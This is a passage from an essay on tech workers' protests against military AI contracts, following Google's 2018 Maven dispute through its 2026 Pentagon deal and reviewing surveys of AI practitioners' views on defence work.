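Hassabis has since maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", which is hard to reconcile with a post he co-wrote removing two of them. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance, so that they cannot talk themselves out of it when the benefits look large. This criticism is fair, because if a company has named a use it will not pursue, an employee or a journalist can point to a contract that breaks the rule. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a contract fails a cost-benefit test when only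 the company sees the estimates.

### The Pentagon deal of 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court.

Inside Google, Turner organised a petition asking Dean, now the company's chief scientist, to oppose a similar deal, and about 250 research staff signed it in a day or so at the end of February. In March Dean joined a legal brief in support of Anthropic. In late April more than 600 employees, including directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai, according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind workers vote to unionize following Google's Pentagon AI deal*. They asked Google to refuse all classified work. They called this the only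 way to guarantee that nobody would associate Google with harmful uses, in a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

News of the signed deal broke the next day. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by 4 May (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). By then the Pentagon had named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

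Experts told Nolan that the contract's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are not enforceable against the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. In 2018, by contrast, Google had at least kept the power to interpret its own limits.

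DeepMind employees in Britain then voted to unionise, and Nolan (2026) described their campaign as a bid for the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts, a decision that had become "unavoidable". Turner also left. Sofia Liguori, who resigned in October, had joined DeepMind to work on routing power through electricity grids. Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, by taking sick leave and holiday, Biddle reported. Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including its AI principles. It had told staff in an internal memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

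The deal also raised the question of whether some signers of the 2018 pledge were still keeping it. Musk had signed the pledge as head of SpaceX, and by 2026 both SpaceX and his AI company xAI had accepted terms similar to Google's. Dean, Hassabis and Legg, who had also signed the pledge, were all at Google when it made the deal. Turner argued that they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold it, or quit. Dean had left Google by early August. Turner counts this as honouring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

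A signer who stayed could reply that permitting a use is different from working on it. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on something like a drone. That is a reasonable defence for now, but it would be more convincing if Google could find out what the Pentagon does with its models. Andreas Kirsch, the other researcher who resigned in October, thought the company had little insight into this.

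### How long the protest's effects lasted

The 2018 protest probably cost Google a good deal of business and led it to adopt a rule that lasted almost seven years. The protest still had some influence after the rule was gone. In an article Turner quotes, *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after the 2018 protests. They grew more concerned that Google might pull out again when they saw its researchers back Anthropic in court. This may have slowed the negotiations, but Google had a deal less than six weeks later.

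The same tactics worked far less well the second time. The 2026 letter drew about a quarter as many signatures as the Maven letter, and some staff had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly told them about it. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had learned from the episode. The Maven dispute had begun on an internal mailing list, and Google later closed many of these lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. She added that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers.

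Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. Google stood to lose a contract in 2018, but by 2026 its executives had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor while rivals accepted the terms. Executives who shared their employees' doubts might still have signed. So the failure in 2026 is weak evidence that petitions no longer work at all, but better evidence that they don't work against that much government pressure.

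OpenAI's case suggests that publicity matters more than the number of signatures. When OpenAI took a Pentagon deal after Anthropic's refusal, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI had published only part of the contract, but Bullock thought it offered a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's contract did not. Google's agreement came later and attracted less attention, even from Google's own staff.

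Google has kept some limits in practice. Turner reports that it stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. But reviewers can turn down a drone because they know what it is for, and they have much less information for judging a contract that allows any lawful use.

Turner proposed a framework to Google to address this. A seven-member review body, staffed by the chief scientist, would have advised on contracts. Management could have overruled it, but all AI employees would have received a yearly report listing each time that happened. Anyone who wanted to dissolve the body would have had to give notice and disclose its unresolved findings. The framework would not have forced Google to reject the Pentagon's terms, but employees would have learned when the company was setting a promise aside, while they still had some chance to object.

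## What surveys of researchers found

The signatures on the Maven letter don't show whether employees who didn't sign disagreed with it, quietly agreed or never saw it. Two research teams surveyed practitioners more systematically, one in autumn 2019 and the other in spring 2020, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Conference authors in 2019

Baobao Zhang and five colleagues invited 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to take a survey, and 524 (17%) responded. The team asked how they felt about other researchers working on particular uses of AI. 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for military logistics, such as software that plans the movement of supplies. These figures exclude people who were opposed but not strongly, so total opposition was higher.

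The researchers also asked about Google's withdrawal from Maven, which 59% supported and 9% opposed. Since Maven was not an autonomous weapon, opposition to machines that choose whom to kill cannot fully explain the support. But a professor loses nothing by approving of another organisation's decision to give up a contract. Some may also have wanted Google in particular to stay out because of the personal data it holds, without objecting to a defence contractor doing the same work.

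Asked what they would do about work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to.

### Industry professionals in 2020

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed people in American companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). The two halves of the title are respondents' reasons for and against working for the Defense Department. The researchers used LinkedIn to find people with skills such as machine learning or computer vision in six metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Of those, 160 (4%) responded.

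The main question in CSET's survey was whether people felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. Only 140 people answered it, of whom 38% (about 53 people) were positive, 39% neutral and 24% (about 33 people) negative. Few felt strongly either way. Respondents on the West Coast were no more hostile than those on the East Coast, which doesn't fit the popular picture of a rebellious Silicon Valley.

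People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon-funded research were more positive, especially if they had worked on the project themselves. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people who object to defence work may avoid such employers. Some respondents did say that concerns about the department had affected where they chose to work, but the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

When respondents wrote down the best reason for taking such work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their own country, and 40% mentioned research and funding opportunities, including access to unusual data and equipment. For the best reason against it, 59% gave the risk of causing harm. Some had a specific harm in mind, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while others did not want to help kill people. The next most common reason was limits on publishing and other constraints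 on research.

When people chose from a list, interesting problems became the most popular benefit. Aiken told Axios that the biggest draw was "cutting-edge research on complex problems" (*AI talent appears open to working on defense*, 2020). Aiken and colleagues suggest that their list may have offered too few ways to express a wish to do good. People may also give the most respectable reason when they write their own. Discomfort with how the department might use the work was the most common downside with both methods.

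Supporters and opponents would also respond to different appeals. A greater foreign threat to the United States would make 40% of supporters more willing, but only 9% of opponents. The argument that democracies need the work therefore seems to appeal mainly to people who already support the work. Among opponents, 45% said an administrative or non-combat purpose would make them more willing, compared with 25% of supporters. Both groups most often chose providing a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief.

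General promises about ethics had less effect. The Defense Department had adopted AI ethics principles in February 2020, but 67% of respondents were not at all familiar with them. After receiving a link to the text, more than half said the principles did not change their willingness, though almost everyone whose willingness did change became more willing.

### How much the purpose matters

Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which respondents read about a hypothetical Defense Department contract that their employer was considering bidding for. Depending on the respondent, the contract was for software to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, or AI for the department's back-office operations. The weather and headset projects each had two versions, one for the United States alone and one involving its allies,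 which made five descriptions in all.

Willingness to take part was 86% for the American disaster-relief project, 81% for the version with allies, and 42% for the American headset project. It was 64% across all five descriptions, which implies that a little over half were willing in the two remaining groups, back-office work and headsets for use with allies. Whether the project was American or international made no significant difference.

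Each group had only 19 to 27 people. The 42% represents 8 people out of 19, so sampling error alone would make anything from about 23% to 64% plausible. For the American relief project, which 18 out of 21 people accepted, the range is about 65% to 95%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that purpose matters, but a poor estimate of how many engineers would refuse battlefield work.

Back-office work was also significantly less attractive than disaster relief, although it sounds harmless. This may be because weather prediction has obvious beneficiaries, whereas making an army's administration more efficient helps with whatever the army does next. Google's point that it was only helping analysts sort images would not reassure engineers who reason this way.

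Respondents then said what they would do if their employer bid on the projects. Across all the projects, 36% would express interest in joining, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid the work. Avoiding the work was the most common response to the headset projects. Some people would raise concerns with a superior, but very few would resign, threaten to resign or protest in public.

Neither weather prediction nor a headset is much like Maven. The headset is closer because, like Maven, it helps people who fight. Fewer than half of a very small group would have worked on the American version. Three-quarters of AI professionals were positive or neutral about defence work, but a manager who read only that headline result could have badly misjudged how staff would react to a contract for analysing drone footage.

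### Why the results seem to clash

The two surveys sampled different groups. Zhang's respondents came from around the world, and 80% worked in academia, as Aiken and colleagues note. CSET's respondents worked for companies in the United States, and 81% of those who gave their citizenship were American. Researchers outside the United States have less reason to feel a duty to the Pentagon, and people whose employers already sell to it may be used to the idea of working with the military.

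Aiken and colleagues cite a 2019 *BuzzFeed News* poll, which covered a broader group than Zhang's survey. In it, 59% agreed that "tech companies should work with the US government on military projects". By coincidence, 59% of Zhang's respondents backed Google's withdrawal. Most of those polled by *BuzzFeed* worked in IT services and technology roles, and it gave little information about how it had found them.

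The questions differed at least as much. Zhang's team asked whether other researchers should work on a specific use, while CSET's main question was about the respondent's own work on defence projects in general. Someone who strongly opposed autonomous weapons but was happy to help the Pentagon forecast hurricanes would count as an opponent in Zhang's survey and a supporter in CSET's.

The two surveys conflict much less on similar questions. Few of the conference authors Zhang surveyed strongly opposed logistics work, and most of the engineers CSET surveyed would have joined a disaster-relief project. In both surveys, resistance grew as the work came closer to combat. The strong support for Google's withdrawal is harder to reconcile with CSET's results, and probably reflects academics' greater scepticism of the military.

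RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military, published *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. In *Study Recruitment Plan*, Ryseff had cited the recent growth in employee activism as a reason for the study. Between December 2020 and April 2021, RAND surveyed software engineers and other technical staff, drawn from three Silicon Valley companies, defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. RAND described possible military uses of AI to them that varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and the amount of human oversight.

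CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* found that respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses such as auditing financial transactions, helping in natural disasters and managing battlefield supplies. They were also comfortable with using force to intercept unmanned weapons, so they did not object to all uses of force. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. AI that recommended lethal force but left the decision to a person also caused significant concern. That scenario is closer to Maven than anything in CSET's experiment, although Maven's software only flagged objects and did not recommend attacking them.

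iHLS's *AI for Military Uses* reported that about a third of the respondents at the three Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that nearly 90% of participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from aggression, and that more than 75% in every group saw Russia and China as serious threats, so pacifism does not seem to explain the discomfort. But almost 20% of the defence contractors' engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with less than 2% of the Silicon Valley respondents.

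RAND asked what people were comfortable with the military doing. CSET, comparing the two studies, notes that this is a lower bar than asking what they would do themselves. An engineer may accept that an army needs targeting software and still not want to write it.

### The people who did not answer

All these percentages describe only the people who replied. RAND's 1,178 responses came from 1.1% of the people it invited, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences in opinion between people who reply and people who don't.

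If people with a negative view of defence work were half as likely as everyone else to answer CSET's survey, the 24% of respondents who held that view would correspond to about 39% of those invited. If they were twice as likely to answer, it would correspond to about 14%. Nobody knows the direction or size of any such bias.

The same test weakens Zhang's main result less. Strong opposition to autonomous weapons would be between 41% and 73% instead of 58%, and strong opposition to logistics would be between 3% and 11% instead of 6%. The gap between the two would remain large under either assumption.

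Aiken and colleagues checked for bias in who responded. Respondents resembled the people invited in location and size of employer, and removing references to defence and security from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate. The resemblance is helpful but is little guide to opinions, since engineers in the same office can disagree completely. The invitation test was weak because each round went to only 300 people, which means around ten replies at a response rate of 3% or 4%. The researchers call their results a first step and "not definitive conclusions".

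Engineers who distrusted the Pentagon also had an obvious reason not to take part in RAND's survey. The draft invitation said that the Defense Department had funded the survey and would have access to the responses, though it promised to keep them confidential. RAND was right to disclose this, but it means the finding that there was no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the military may be too optimistic. The finding of discomfort with unsupervised lethal force is more convincing, because that discomfort appeared even among people willing to answer a Pentagon-funded survey.

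### Threatening to resign and resigning

In Zhang's survey, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. The proportion who resigned at Google over Maven was far smaller, at about a dozen employees, or roughly one for every 300 who signed the letter.

The small number of resignations over Maven does not show that almost everybody who says they would resign is bluffing. Maven was not an autonomous weapon, so someone who would resign over autonomous weapons could consistently have stayed at Google. The 31% also includes people who would only threaten to resign, and they would have no need to leave if the threat worked. Within weeks of the first reported departures, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, which removed the main reason for anyone else to go. The count of resignations could also be too low, since it misses anyone who left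 later without giving a reason.

The two groups also differ. Most of Zhang's respondents were academics imagining a decision their university was unlikely to force on them, while a Google engineer had to consider a salary, perhaps a visa, and the prospect of finding another job. People usually find it easier to predict what they believe than what they will give up for it, so the true figure for a real autonomous-weapons project would probably be well below 31%. It could still be far higher than the figure for Maven, and a company could be in trouble after losing far fewer than a third of its researchers if those who left were hard to replace.

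CSET's results are a better guide to ordinary defence projects, where few people considered resigning and more would avoid the work. Such avoidance may be common, but outsiders would rarely see it. It also depends on people knowing what their work is for, and only 17% of CSET's respondents said they always knew who was funding their projects.

### Opinion since 2021

No survey of AI researchers or engineers appears to have measured their views on defence work since Google removed the weapons clause from its principles in 2025. Since RAND's fieldwork, Russia has invaded Ukraine, drones have become central to the fighting, and the leading AI companies have signed contracts with the Pentagon. These events could have made practitioners more willing to help the military or more afraid of what they would be helping with, and the older surveys cannot show which.

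*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest newer survey, which had a different focus. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about a variety of issues. Karanam, a member of the University College London team, describes an open question put to experts in more than 90 countries: "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents could mention weapons, but that would not show what they would decide about their own work. The team collected the answers in summer 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), well before the latest dispute at Google.

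Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about military AI for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Many of these practitioners would be customers for such systems, so their answers do not show what the engineers who build the systems think.

Protests provide some evidence of current feeling, but they have the same limitation as the 2018 petition. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. Opposing the government in court under one's own name takes some courage, so these people presumably cared a good deal. But their number is almost no evidence of how the thousands of colleagues who did not sign felt.

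At a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris in February 2026, Stuart Russell said the association would probably poll its members on whether to support Anthropic. He imagined a press release announcing that "92% (or whatever it turns out to be)" were in favour. Turner, who had pressed Russell to act and paid $75 to join in order to vote, reports that the poll never took place.

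The proposed vote would have been a poor measure of the profession's views. The members had chosen to join an association for safe and ethical AI, and its interim director had encouraged others at the conference to join and vote. The question was also whether the government should force Anthropic to permit uses the company had ruled out, so an engineer happy to work on another project like Maven could still have voted in Anthropic's favour.
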